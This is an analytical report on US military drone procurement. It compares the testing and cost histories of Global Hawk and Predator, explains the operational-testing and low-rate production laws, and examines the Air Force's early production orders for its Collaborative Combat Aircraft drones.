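GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004) reported that the Air Force planned to buy almost half of the RQ-4Bs before a production model had flown in tests. All 44 would be built or on order by the time testers were due to report on the advanced radar in 2011. Testing of the original model was also behind schedule. By July 2004, the team had completed about 10% of the flight test points due by September. GAO recommended buying only the aircraft needed for testing until the Pentagon had made a new case for the programme. The Pentagon refused, arguing that it was managing the risks and that a pause would cause delays and cost money.

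The average cost of a Global Hawk had already risen to $123.2 million by 2004, mostly because the Air Force had decided it wanted a more capable aircraft. Little of the increase came from overlapping development with production. Development cost per aircraft rose from about $14 million in the 2001 plan to $51 million in 2004, because a much larger total was spread over fewer aircraft. The average purchase cost, which excludes development, fell slightly from $70.8 million to $69.6 million.

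The overlap between development and production caused problems soon after the factory began building the RQ-4B in July 2004. Production had started on the assumption that the aircraft would be much like the earlier model. Within a year, engineers had made more than 2,000 changes, over half of them major, to a set of 1,400 drawings. The company making the tail scrapped seven of the first eight main structural parts because of design changes and manufacturing faults. The development contract overran by $209 million.

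In April 2005 the Air Force told Congress that Global Hawk's procurement cost per aircraft was 18% above the 2002 baseline. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, the Pentagon must notify Congress when a programme's unit cost grows by 15%, and must certify that the programme is essential when it grows by 25%. GAO then found that the Air Force had left out $401 million and that the true increase was 31%. The Air Force notified Congress in December that the programme had breached the 25% limit.

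A representative of the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, told Mullen (2006, *Northrop Grumman Defends Global Hawk Cost*) that changing the aircraft during production was a strength of the programme. That view is reasonable for a new sensor that fits into an existing bay, but harder to accept for a new wing and fuselage, where each change can turn finished parts into scrap.

### What the new model could do

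The Air Force ran the operational test of the Block 30, the RQ-4B version that carried both kinds of sensor, from October to December 2010. Three aircraft were supposed to provide useful coverage for 55% of a 30-day period. DOT&E's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Block 30 Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2011) gave a figure of 27%, from a simulation based on the test data, because parts failed often and spares ran out. At an easier pace of two or three flights a week, the aircraft delivered about 40% of the coverage requested.

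The cameras and imaging radar met most requirements. The signals sensor, a main reason for building the larger aircraft, did badly. Only 40 of 152 trials against radar signals, and 6 of 75 against communications, produced the expected intelligence report. Some of the trouble came from inexperience, since most of the operators and analysts had never attempted a complete, realistic mission with the sensor before the test.

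DOT&E found the Block 30 unsuitable, and ineffective for the near-continuous surveillance the Air Force had planned. The Air Force's testers again rated effectiveness more favorably, but this time they too judged the aircraft "not suitable", according to Military Periscope (2011). The Air Force had bought ten Block 30s since 2005 and intended to buy up to 26 more. Because it was buying in lots, it could still choose whether to buy the rest. The Pentagon's 2013 budget proposed stopping production and retiring the aircraft already delivered, and officials put off the decision on full-rate production, DOT&E reported.

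The fleet survived, and by 2017 the Air Force had corrected most of its reliability problems, according to DOT&E, although disruption from the retirement plan had prevented a full test to confirm this. DOT&E judged the Block 40, which carried the advanced radar, suitable for the pace of operations at the time, with much better results than the Block 30 had achieved in 2010. However, the Air Force had still bought ahead of testing, scheduling all 11 Block 40s for delivery before their operational test.

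### How much of the damage came from overlap

Predator also acquired a larger successor, the Predator B, later called the Reaper. The Air Force first planned to buy it much as it was buying Global Hawk, but senior leaders intervened. They made it a separate programme with its own decision points and a limited first version. GAO compared the two programmes in constant 2006 dollars:

| | Global Hawk, March 2001 to January 2006 | Predator B, February 2004 to January 2006 |
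|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $925m to $2,459m | $154m to $178m |
| Planned aircraft | 63 to 51 | 63, unchanged |
| Average cost per aircraft, including development | $75.6m to $130.5m | $17.3m to $19.2m |

Predator B was a simpler aircraft, and its programme was only two years old, so there had been less time for problems to appear. But its development and production also overlapped. The Air Force planned to buy 21 of the 63 aircraft before operational testing finished and expected to modify about ten of them afterwards. The programme differed in that prototypes had already flown and almost all the technology was mature. In 2009 DOT&E found the aircraft suitable and effective at attacking targets, but could not assess how well it searched for them because its radar was not properly integrated.

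Ordering aircraft before testing is complete therefore seems to do most harm when the design is still changing. Ordering a third of the fleet early led to a list of modifications for Predator B, whereas early orders for a Global Hawk airframe that existed only in drawings led to scrapped parts and a breach of the legal cost limits. Two programmes are too few to prove this, but the reason is fairly clear, since a design change costs more when more parts have already been made.

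The amount of money at risk also mattered. The entire original Predator programme was to cost about $605 million, less than the roughly $750 million the Air Force planned to request for Global Hawk in 2006 alone.

Early fielding also takes people and aircraft away from development. Air Force and company officials blamed much of Global Hawk's delay on repeated deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq, which took staff, ground stations and equipment. In *Perspectives on Acquisition, Test, and Early Fielding of UAV Systems*, Cook called this a "dual-program problem" because the developers had to keep improving the aircraft already at war while designing the one the service had meant to buy. Cook worked at DOT&E and might be expected to favour testing, but GAO also found that deployments raised costs and caused delays, while giving the aircraft a valuable, realistic test. Because the Air Force already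 had early RQ-4Bs, it could convert them to relay communications, a job nobody had ordered them for, when commanders in the Middle East urgently needed it.

### The people on the ground

The hardware lessons apply to the CCA most directly. The signals sensor weighed more than the RQ-4B's designers had allowed for, which left that version with no room for growth. A CCA would have the same problem if its onboard computer lacked the capacity to run later software.

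The lessons about operations carry over less well, because neither aircraft relied on software to choose tactics. Predator's pilots flew it by hand, with stick and rudder. Global Hawk could taxi, take off and land automatically, and when its control station lost power twice in Australia, it flew its programmed route until a backup generator came on. But a pilot supervised it from the ground, and planning a new mission took about four weeks.

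Crews made up for many of Predator's faults by learning which weather to avoid and how to get results from poor equipment. A fighter pilot directing a CCA can avoid giving it tasks it does badly, but has little time to help it through the tasks it accepts, and engineers have to find any workarounds inside the mission software. Better pilot training also helped reduce Predator's accident rate. The nearest equivalent for a CCA is a software update, but any new fault in an update reaches every aircraft at once, while a badly trained crew endangers only the aircraft it is flying.

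Predator's combat record is least useful for predicting how well autonomous aircraft will use weapons, because Predator's crews watched the video, decided what they were looking at and fired the missiles themselves. Its hundreds of thousands of flight hours provide plenty of evidence about engines, radio links and human judgement, but almost none about how well software can find a target and present it to a busy pilot for approval.

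## American rules on testing before full production

In 1989, Congress made operational testing a condition of full production. The rule applies only to the decision to move beyond low-rate production, and a buyer can order many aircraft before then. The Air Force could therefore order Global Hawks for years before testing them. Congress has since created a faster acquisition route that is exempt from the rule.

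### What a major programme must do

US law bars the most expensive weapons programs, legally called "major defense acquisition programs", from going beyond low-rate initial production until they complete their initial operational test. The rule is section 4171 of Title 10, the part of US law on the armed forces, and appears in the U.S. Code's chapter *Test and Evaluation*. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the process. The director is a civilian whom the President picks and the Senate approves, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

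Before testing, the director approves the test plan and its funding in writing and decides how many aircraft the testers need. After testing, the director reports whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Defense Secretary and congressional committees receive identical reports. The Secretary may attach comments but cannot change the report, and the Pentagon may not decide on full production until the committees have it.

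To protect the quality of the evidence, the law also bars the maker's employees from taking part in the test, unless the Pentagon plans to have them support the weapon in combat too, and it does not count modelling or simulation alone as an operational test. DOT&E could use a simulation to estimate Global Hawk's coverage because it had flight results to use as inputs.

The law requires the director to report before the decision on full production, but it sets no standard that the weapon must meet and leaves officials to decide which results would justify stopping. When DOT&E found the Global Hawk Block 30 unsuitable, section 4171 would not have stopped the Pentagon from approving full production. A bad report makes approval embarrassing, and Congress can still refuse the money.

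The report can also come after the weapon is in use. In 2006, when Predator and Global Hawk were already flying in wars, Congress added a clause for weapons approved for operational use or procurement money before the decision on full production. The director must then report "as soon as practicable" after that approval.

The law requires only one initial test, which is a bigger gap for an aircraft whose software changes every few weeks. The director's verdict covers "the items or components actually tested", which for a CCA would include one version of the mission autonomy. Section 4171 does not require another test when the next version arrives. The programme also pays for its own tests, so a manager who wants to fly more test missions must fund them from the budget that buys the aircraft.

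### How large the first order may be

Section 4231, which the U.S. Code lists under *Major systems*, covers the quantity built in low-rate production. The official who approves a weapon's full development (milestone B) also sets this quantity and must approve any later increase. If the quantity is more than 10% of the planned total, the Pentagon must explain why to Congress.

Global Hawk shows how little the 10% threshold restrains a determined buyer. The Air Force first planned to buy six of 63 aircraft in low-rate production, just under 10%, then revised the plan to 20 of 51, or 39%. For a fleet of 500 CCAs, it would have to explain any low-rate quantity above 50, and could then go ahead.

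The law defines low-rate production as the minimum quantity necessary to supply aircraft for testing, set up a production base, and allow an orderly increase towards full-rate production. Testing requires a limited number of aircraft, but the number needed for an orderly increase depends on how fast the buyer eventually wants to build them, so an ambitious production plan can justify a large "minimum". This helps explain how the F-35's supply chain could grow so large before full-rate production.

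Congress's recent reforms have left the testing rule unchanged, according to the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, which listed no amendment after 2021 when checked on 12 November 2026. The 10% rule in section 4231 was as described above in November 2025, weeks before the defence act for fiscal 2026 became law. That act amended or repealed 86 provisions of earlier defence acts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), so it is worth checking the rule's current wording before relying on it.

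### The middle tier

Congress created the faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", in the fiscal 2016 defence act and wrote it permanently into Title 10 in the fiscal 2025 act, according to Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA*. The U.S. Code's *Middle tier of acquisition for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding* describes programmes meant to take two to five years. Rapid prototyping uses new technology to build prototypes that troops could take into the field, while rapid fielding produces systems and delivers them to units.

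Middle-tier programmes are exempt from the testing rule in section 4171 because the Pentagon does not classify them as major defence acquisition programmes, even when they cost as much. They must still follow Pentagon testing policy. A 2020 instruction covers the middle tier and requires every programme to test its defences against cyberattack. The Pentagon can rewrite its own instructions, but only Congress can change section 4171.

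DOT&E can also choose to oversee a middle-tier programme, though it rarely does. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand this work. By February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

On this route, a decision to start buying a weapon can depend heavily on a few test flights. The Air Force cut the number of test flights for a hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, and officials told GAO that there was still "effectively zero margin" in the schedule, Breaking Defense reported. The programme considered the first three flights critical to the decision on whether to start buying the missile in fiscal 2027. Engineers learn much more from a flight than whether it succeeded, but by the arithmetic used earlier for a first lot, three successes in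 three flights would show with 90% confidence only that the missile works more than about 46% of the time.

GAO mainly criticises what the services put on this route. Its July 2026 assessment covered 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, including 23 in the middle tier that were together worth at least $49 billion. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes had entered the route with immature technology. It also found that seven of the eight programmes it examined on this point still had technology that needed more development. Some programmes were finishing without producing anything that troops could use.

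Congress created this route for innovative technology. GAO accepts that the services should work on immature technology, but wants them to do so outside programmes on this route until the technology is ready. A programme that depends on several unfinished technologies must wait for whichever takes longest. GAO therefore recommended that Pentagon policy require these programmes either to start with only mature technology or to develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

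The CCA's design follows part of this advice, because engineers can develop the mission autonomy without delaying the airframe. But the Air Force is ordering airframes while that work continues, so it could have finished aircraft before their software is ready. GAO's report individually assesses 12 Air Force programmes, but not the CCA.

### Which rules bind the CCA

The price of the CCA and the form of its contracts do not establish which route it is on. Five hundred aircraft at $25 million each would cost $12.5 billion, which is above the cost threshold for a major programme, but so are most of the middle-tier programmes that GAO reviews. The June 2026 contracts suggest the major route because they covered engineering development, the phase that a milestone B decision approves. This evidence is weak, because the contracts also covered production and the Pentagon lets a programme combine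 several routes.

If the CCA is a major programme, an official must set its low-rate production quantity, DOT&E must approve its operational test plan, and full production must wait for DOT&E's report. If it is a middle-tier programme, the Air Force can go from prototypes to working squadrons with only the operational tests that Pentagon policy and its own leaders require. A published milestone B decision that states a low-rate quantity would be good evidence that the stricter rules apply.

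The software may come under different rules from the aircraft. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to prefer a separate route for all software development in their weapons. A CCA airframe could then go through one set of reviews and its mission autonomy through another, and an official could approve each without anyone having tested the combination that will fly in combat.

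Even on the major route, Section 4171 would not stop the first lots, which the Air Force is ordering now, because low-rate production exists partly to supply aircraft for the test. The rule would start to matter when the Air Force wanted to move beyond low-rate production, and it could delay that move by ordering more low-rate lots.

### A smaller test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office had 126 civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant or not required by law, and that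 it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year.

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some were overseeing types of weapons they did not know well. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps, and the Air Force is considering using the CCA to jam radar. Work also stopped on a support contract with IDA, which holds much of the test data, disrupting access to that data for about two months.

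The office has since regained some of its posts. GAO counted 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, up from 30 the previous June. The air warfare team, which would normally deal with an aircraft like the CCA, fell from 14 posts to four, then rose to six. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had ended or merged with others, but the office dropped some because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

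DOT&E staff told GAO that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented" shortcomings. They had an interest in saying so, since their office had just lost most of its people, but the history of older drones supports them. Air Force testers rated both Predator and the Global Hawk Block 30 more favourably than DOT&E did. Without a strong DOT&E, the Air Force's ratings might have been the only ones. The saving is also small. Spread over the 265 programmes the office oversees, $300 million is a little over $1 million each, far less than the price of one CCA.

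DOT&E staff also worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require some form of DOT&E oversight for middle-tier programmes.

Testing autonomous weapons requires more of this expertise. The Pentagon issued a manual in 2024 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but testers need time and knowledge to apply it. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the director to have "sufficient professional staff" but doesn't give a number.

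### Speed, and what causes the delay

The case for moving faster includes saving lives as well as money. While a useful weapon is held back until its test report is finished, people fight with whatever they already have. If a CCA arrives late, a pilot might have to fly into air defences that a drone could have faced instead.

The reforms of late 2025 reflect this thinking. According to GAO, the Acquisition Transformation Strategy, which the Pentagon published in November, calls for test plans tailored to the size and type of programme. It also explores a new route for delivering a complete "kill chain", everything needed to find a target and strike it, within 24 months of commanders asking for one. Some of its measures would tighten control of the middle tier, such as using plans for maturing technology for oversight, while others would loosen it, such as letting reviews of a prototype's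 technology cover only whether the parts work together.

Congress then passed the fiscal 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to supply weapons "expeditiously" and to check them through experiments and direct contact with the people who will use them. Senator John Barrasso said that bureaucratic hurdles had slowed production and stifled innovation (GovCIO Media, *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*). The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) observes that the act's objectives are not new, but that Congress has given them more prominence.

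GAO also wants programmes to move faster, but it disagrees with the reformers mainly about the cause of the delay. It thinks the services lose time by setting detailed requirements too early and by building programmes around technology that does not yet work. Less testing would not solve either problem. GAO also points out that earlier reforms with the same aim did not change the slow sequence in which the Pentagon develops weapons.

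In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon start testing sooner and repeat it. Its 13 recommendations included bringing testers into a programme's planning and collecting users' opinions throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Some of the delays GAO found had mundane causes. Air Force officials working on the T-7 training jet had trouble getting data promptly and moving large files under cybersecurity rules, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Better computer systems would speed up this testing without removing any of it.

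The auditors have the better evidence on what causes most of the delay, since programmes on the fast route are late too. Some tests may still not be worth waiting for. The reformers' argument is most convincing on crashes of attritable aircraft and much weaker on weapons, since the people a mistaken strike would kill gain nothing from early delivery.

### Who can enlarge an order, and who can stop one

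The reforms also replace officials who each ran a set of separate programmes with "portfolio acquisition executives", who are to manage groups of related weapons. While Congress was negotiating the fiscal 2026 act, the Senate wanted to let these executives change a weapon's requirements on their own, and the House was more cautious, according to Defense One (2026).

A manager like this could make a gate work better, because someone who can move money from a disappointing drone to a promising missile has less to lose by stopping the drone. The manager of a single programme would lose the money, and so has a reason to keep ordering. However, the same power would let an enthusiast enlarge an order early.

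So far the services have been reluctant to hand over that power. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, found that their reform plans did not fully allow portfolio managers to make such trade-offs. It attributed this to hesitation within the services and the difficulty of coordinating requirements, budgets and purchasing, which different officials have long handled separately. Scanlon's (2026) *Military acquisition reforms risk keeping old system 'under a new label'* warns that the overhaul could leave the old system in place.

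GAO recommended that the Air Force give portfolio managers authority over money and priorities, but none of its recommendations to the Air Force deals with who may approve a larger order. For a major programme, section 4231 already left approval of any increase to the official who set the low-rate quantity. That official may well want the weapon to succeed, and the section gives DOT&E no veto.

Congress may change some of this in the defence act for fiscal 2027. The House and Senate released versions on 8 December 2026, with differences still to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on deputy directors for DOT&E; the 2025 reorganisation abolished the senior posts with that title. Other sections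 cover an alternative testing route for selected programmes and moving low-cost weapons from development into production.

The bill would also bar trainee pilots from flying the T-7 until further testing and repairs are complete, although the Air Force has already decided to start producing it. This restricts the use of the aircraft rather than its purchase. Congress could do the same with the CCA by letting squadrons receive and fly the aircraft but forbidding them to use its weapons until test results support doing so. The Air Force would still risk money on aircraft that perform poorly, but it would not risk the lives of people on the ground.

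## The US Air Force's first drone wingmen: from five bidders to three production lots

American law leaves the size of the early CCA orders largely to the Air Force. In 29 months, the Air Force went from paying five companies for designs to signing production contracts with two of them. Three months later, the Air Force secretary announced a target more than three times as large as the one given with the contracts, to be met only two or three years later.

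Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman received initial contracts in January 2024. That April the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build what the Congressional Research Service calls "production-representative test articles", prototypes similar enough to the production aircraft for their test results to be informative about it. Both companies had an earlier drone to work from. Anduril had bought a smaller firm, Blue Force Technologies, which had developed a large drone called Fury. General Atomics based its bid on the XQ-67A, an experimental drone designed more for endurance than for speed or agility. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew that October.

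The Air Force spent almost $1.91 billion developing CCAs between fiscal 2024 and April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is more than the service wanted for the first year of production.

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies contracts covering engineering development and production together. The YFQ-42A had first flown less than ten months earlier and had resumed flying four weeks earlier, after the April crash. Officials said the crash had not affected the decision. Combining the two stages, which a cautious buyer would keep separate, removed one of the points at which the Air Force would normally have stopped to review the results.

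### What the contracts cover

The contracts cover the first three lots of Increment 1, the Air Force's name for its first generation of CCAs. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, told reporters more production contracts for Increment 1 would follow, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. He did not say how the Air Force would divide the lots between the two companies. The number it orders will depend partly on how well each company can deliver "capability at speed and scale".

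That phrase is the only public clue to what would make a later lot larger or smaller. "Capability" may include how well the aircraft works, but "speed and scale" refer to production. A company that expects more orders if it builds quickly has a reason to invest in tooling and suppliers, as the Air Force wants, but less reason to slow production while engineers investigate a fault.

For the June contracts, the Air Force invited new bids from all five original companies instead of extending the 2024 contracts, and it chose the same two winners, Anduril and General Atomics. Reopening the competition may have put some pressure on prices, since neither company could be sure of the order. But both had received two years of government money and had aircraft in the air, so a rival would have needed a very attractive design to overtake them.

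The Air Force keeps the price classified. Helfrich said it met or beat the goal of one-third of the price of an F-35, or roughly $30 million. Nobody outside the programme can check this, because the Air Force has not published the size of the first lot either. Outside estimates of 30 to 40 aircraft are based on assumed prices, so they can't be used to work out the actual price. The Air Force buys the mission software separately, so the aircraft's price may not include everything a CCA needs to carry out a mission.

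Gen. Dale White, who oversees the programme, hinted in March 2026 that officials might accept a higher price. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told a conference that the Air Force was finding more uses for these aircraft, and that how much they could do in place of a crewed fighter "really changes the landscape of how we view cost". He also said the programme was well within the cost limit its leaders had set early on. His reasoning is sound up to a point, since a drone that replaces a fighter is worth more than one that only assists it, but it could also be used to justify steady price increases in an aircraft that is supposed to be cheap enough to lose.

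The Air Force has not said whether the second and third lots are options or firm orders, or how small it could make them. It could probably cancel them, since American government contracts normally allow the government to cancel and pay for the work done so far, but the cost of cancelling is unknown. The Air Force also has not announced any reliability standard that either aircraft must meet before the next lot. One may exist in a classified or internal document, in which case Congress's defence committees might be able to enforce it, but outsiders could not tell whether the Air Force had followed it.

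### From 100 aircraft to 500

The target for the fleet has grown several times, and its wording has become more demanding.

| When announced | Target |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About 1,000 eventually |
| April 2024 | More than 100 "on order or delivered" by 2029, and 1,000 to 2,000 in the long term |
| June 2026 | More than 150 bought by the end of the decade, and about 1,000 eventually |
| September 2026 | At least 500 in service by 2032 |

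An aircraft counts as "on order" once the Air Force signs a contract for it, so the service could have met the 2024 target before receiving any aircraft. The 2032 target requires squadrons to have the aircraft and be able to use them.

The June figures come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced the September target at a conference near Washington and said the aircraft would be "performing many of the same missions that we do with manned fighters today", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Trevithick noted that this was a step up from the plans officials had described shortly before. It was also a large claim, because the Air Force had not yet chosen the aircraft's main software supplier.

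To meet that target, the Air Force would need another 350 aircraft in three years, or about 117 a year, if it has 150 at the end of 2029. If it does not have the first 150 until the end of 2030, it would need 175 a year, more than the roughly 150 a year that the F-35's worldwide supply chain was built to produce. The target is conceivable because a CCA is much simpler than an F-35 and two factories will share the work. But the first lot is only 30 or 40 aircraft, and output would have to increase several times over within about five years.

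The older figure of 1,000 came from an Air Force official's 2023 planning assumption of two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters. A number calculated this way does not fall if the aircraft turn out to be unreliable, and it might rise. If a quarter of the CCAs were under repair at any time, the Air Force would need about 1,330 to have two ready for every fighter. In the earlier worked example, bad news about the aircraft was instead a reason to buy fewer.

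### What Congress has done with the request

Congress had not finalised the 2027 funding by early December 2026. It decides military spending through two laws. The annual defence authorisation act sets out what the Pentagon may do and recommends amounts, and the appropriations act provides the money.

In fiscal 2026 Congress gave the CCA $151 million in the regular budget, about $25 million more than the Air Force had asked for, and $677 million from a one-off package passed the year before, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase*. The one-off package therefore supplied more than four-fifths of the programme's money that year. The 2027 request is about three times as large and falls entirely within the regular budget. It consists of the $996.5 million for the first lot, $150 million to order parts in advance for the second, and $1.37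 billion for research and development. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) also counts spare parts and puts the total at $2.58 billion.

The move to the regular budget makes the CCA's funding more secure than that of the F-35, since 53 of the 85 F-35s in the same request depended on Congress passing another one-off package. The move also deepens the commitment, because a programme with its own large line in the regular budget tends to keep it.

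None of the proposals in Congress would have changed the purchase much. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed the full $2.58 billion. The House authorisation bill initially cut nearly $137 million from CCA research, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. The version that the House passed in July provided $2.44 billion in all, which suggests that the cut survived. House appropriators proposed $2.54 billion, including $977 million for buying aircraft, 2% less than the Air Force wanted for the first lot, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary*.

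The House's research cut, a tenth of the research request, is the largest of these changes. It seems misplaced, because research money pays for finding out whether the aircraft work, yet the bill would leave the order for aircraft almost untouched. The harm depends on which work the Air Force would drop. Delaying studies for a later model would matter less than flying fewer tests of the present ones.

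The authorisation act was still a bill on 8 December, when the U.S. House of Representatives released its latest text. The bill would allow multi-year procurement contracts for the F-35 and F-15EX fighters, which have been in production for years, but not for the CCA. Unless that changes, the Air Force will have to return to Congress for each lot. The bill would also extend a ban on retiring F-22 fighters and limit cuts to the Reaper drone fleet, making it harder for the Air Force to pay for new drones by retiring old aircraft. Funding was even less settled. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five funding bills on 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year.

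Congress has otherwise mostly asked for information. During work on the 2026 budget, House appropriators directed the Air Force to brief them on the CCA every quarter. The House Armed Services Committee asked about planned missions, the controls pilots would use and whether the companies could move from prototypes to full-scale production. Its Senate counterpart asked whether the Air Force's experimental CCA unit was duplicating other testing. Briefings give members a chance to object, but they do not make any funding conditional on test results.

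### The dispute over pace

Air Force leaders want larger early orders partly to deter China. Gen. Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said fielding the aircraft faster would help "deter and, if necessary, defeat any adversary". Meink has pressed for much higher weapons production in general. In March he said the Pentagon had never predicted the number of weapons it now faces, such as the thousands of ballistic missiles held by smaller countries.

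Deterrence depends on how many usable aircraft the Air Force has when a crisis comes, and each one needs both an airframe and working software. Airframes take months or years to build, but once the software works, engineers can quickly copy it to every aircraft. If the software is ready by 2028, the number of airframes will limit the fleet, and ordering early will have given the Air Force more usable aircraft. If it is not ready until 2031, the early airframes will be unusable for years. The case for speed therefore depends on a forecast about the software, which is the part of the aircraft the Air Force knows least about.

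Airframes with poor software could still be of some use. Wilsbach has said that CCAs could help partly by confusing enemy aircraft, and a jet that only flies a set route might draw missiles away from a crewed fighter. But it would be a very expensive decoy, and the Air Force already plans to buy nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years, meant to overwhelm air defences by their numbers.

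The second argument for early orders is that suppliers will not hire people or buy machines for orders that may never come. But both companies have already gone ahead because they expect large orders. General Atomics said on the day of the award that manufacturing was "well underway", and Anduril said it had used its full-rate production methods and tooling on the prototypes. Anduril's Ohio factory produced its first aircraft on 27 July, 40 days after the contract (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). A new combat jet takes longer than that to build, so the company must have started well before the contract.

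The companies' willingness to invest helps the Air Force because their shareholders bear some of the risk. It also weakens the claim that large orders must come before new capacity. If companies will expand on the promise of a fleet of 1,000, the Air Force may be able to get the capacity without ordering many aircraft yet. It could also pay directly for tooling and for parts that take a long time to make. If the software then failed, some of that capacity would stand idle, but this would cost less than a full set of finished aircraft.

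Officials also expect larger orders to reduce the price. Aircraft makers generally find that costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time the total number built doubles, as workers gain practice and engineers remove awkward steps. Suppose the fall is 10% per doubling, and the 150th aircraft from a single factory costs $25 million. The cost of the nth aircraft is then

$25m × (n / 150)^log₂(0.9)

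and the 500th costs about $20.8 million. If two factories share the 500 equally, each has less practice, and the last aircraft from each costs about $23.1 million. These savings are real but fairly small beside the $15 million lost on each disappointing aircraft in the earlier example.

The saving also depends much more on how many aircraft the factory has built than on when it built them. If the Air Force orders slowly, it gets the lower price later, provided that the line keeps running and its experienced workers stay. A better cost argument for speed is that rent, machines and managers cost about the same whether a factory makes 20 aircraft a year or 100, so a very low rate would make each aircraft noticeably more expensive. The Air Force therefore has a reason to avoid tiny lots, but little reason on these grounds to aim for 500 aircraft.

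Sceptics reply that the Air Force ordered the airframes about a year before it expects to choose the mission software. The software may arrive late or need better hardware than the early aircraft carry. The Air Force has tried to reduce the hardware risk by setting common technical standards for airframes and software, but those standards cover how the parts communicate and do not ensure that the computer is powerful enough.

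The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gave the Pentagon a related warning against using multi-year contracts for programmes that "lack design maturity or proven production ability", because such contracts tie up money that it may need for something else. The warning did not single out the CCA, which has no such contract. The committee agreed with the Air Force that companies need steady demand, but thought the Pentagon should provide it through a stable budget plan covering several years. It also asked the services not to change their purchase requests dramatically from one year to the next. A target that goes from 100 to 150 to 500 within six months is hard to reconcile with that advice.

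The sceptics' objection is weak against the first lot, because testers need those aircraft anyway and 30 or 40 split between two designs is not excessive. It is much stronger against large second and third lots, because by then the Air Force would be ordering aircraft to fill squadrons while it still had little experience with their software.

### How far two suppliers and three lots limit the loss

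Having two suppliers protects the Air Force well against a bad airframe or a slow factory. A fault in General Atomics' autopilot would not necessarily ground Anduril's aircraft, and if one company falls behind, the Air Force can move orders to the other. It can also credibly threaten to drop one design, because doing so would not end the programme. On Global Hawk, which had a single supplier, dropping the design would have left the Air Force with nothing to buy.

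Having two aircraft suppliers gives the Air Force almost no protection against disappointing mission software, because it plans to choose one main software provider for all of Increment 1. If that provider's software handles decoys badly on the FQ-42, it will probably handle them badly on the FQ-44. Protection has to come from competition between software companies, which the Air Force is running separately.

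A second airframe makes the software somewhat harder to assess, because the two aircraft handle differently and testers will have to try each new version on both. If the first lot is 40 aircraft divided equally, there will be only 20 of each type to test, and good results on one will be only partial evidence about the other. The Air Force will also need two sets of spare parts and mechanics trained on two designs.

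Buying the aircraft in small lots can limit how much the Air Force loses if the software fails. For 2027 it has asked for about $1.15 billion, roughly the price of nine F-35s in that year's budget, to buy the first lot and order parts for the second. If the software failed completely and the Air Force stopped there, the most it could lose on the aircraft would be that sum plus the cost of engineering development, and it would still own some jets capable of simple jobs. If it discovered the failure later, it would have spent $3.75 billion after buying 150 aircraft at $25 million each, or $12.5 billion after buying 500.

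The Air Force will probably have to request money for the second lot in early 2027, before choosing the software, and could place the order from October 2027, a few months after the choice. Helfrich said that the winning software must by then be good enough for initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit can use the aircraft for a defined set of missions. The Air Force could make the aircraft order depend on this requirement too. But it has applied the requirement to the software companies, and has not said that the second lot will wait if none of them meets it.

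Even if one does, a few months of use will reveal only the more obvious faults. Squadrons are likely to find others in 2028 and 2029, when the third lot is on order or already built. The target of 500 by 2032 makes this worse, because if aircraft take two years to build, the Air Force must order all 500 by the end of 2030. After a first lot of 40, it would have to order the other 460 over about three years, or about 150 a year on average. It could keep the second and third lots small and then order several hundred aircraft at once, or make the second lot much larger than the first. Either way, most of the fleet would be on order before the Air Force had much experience of using it.

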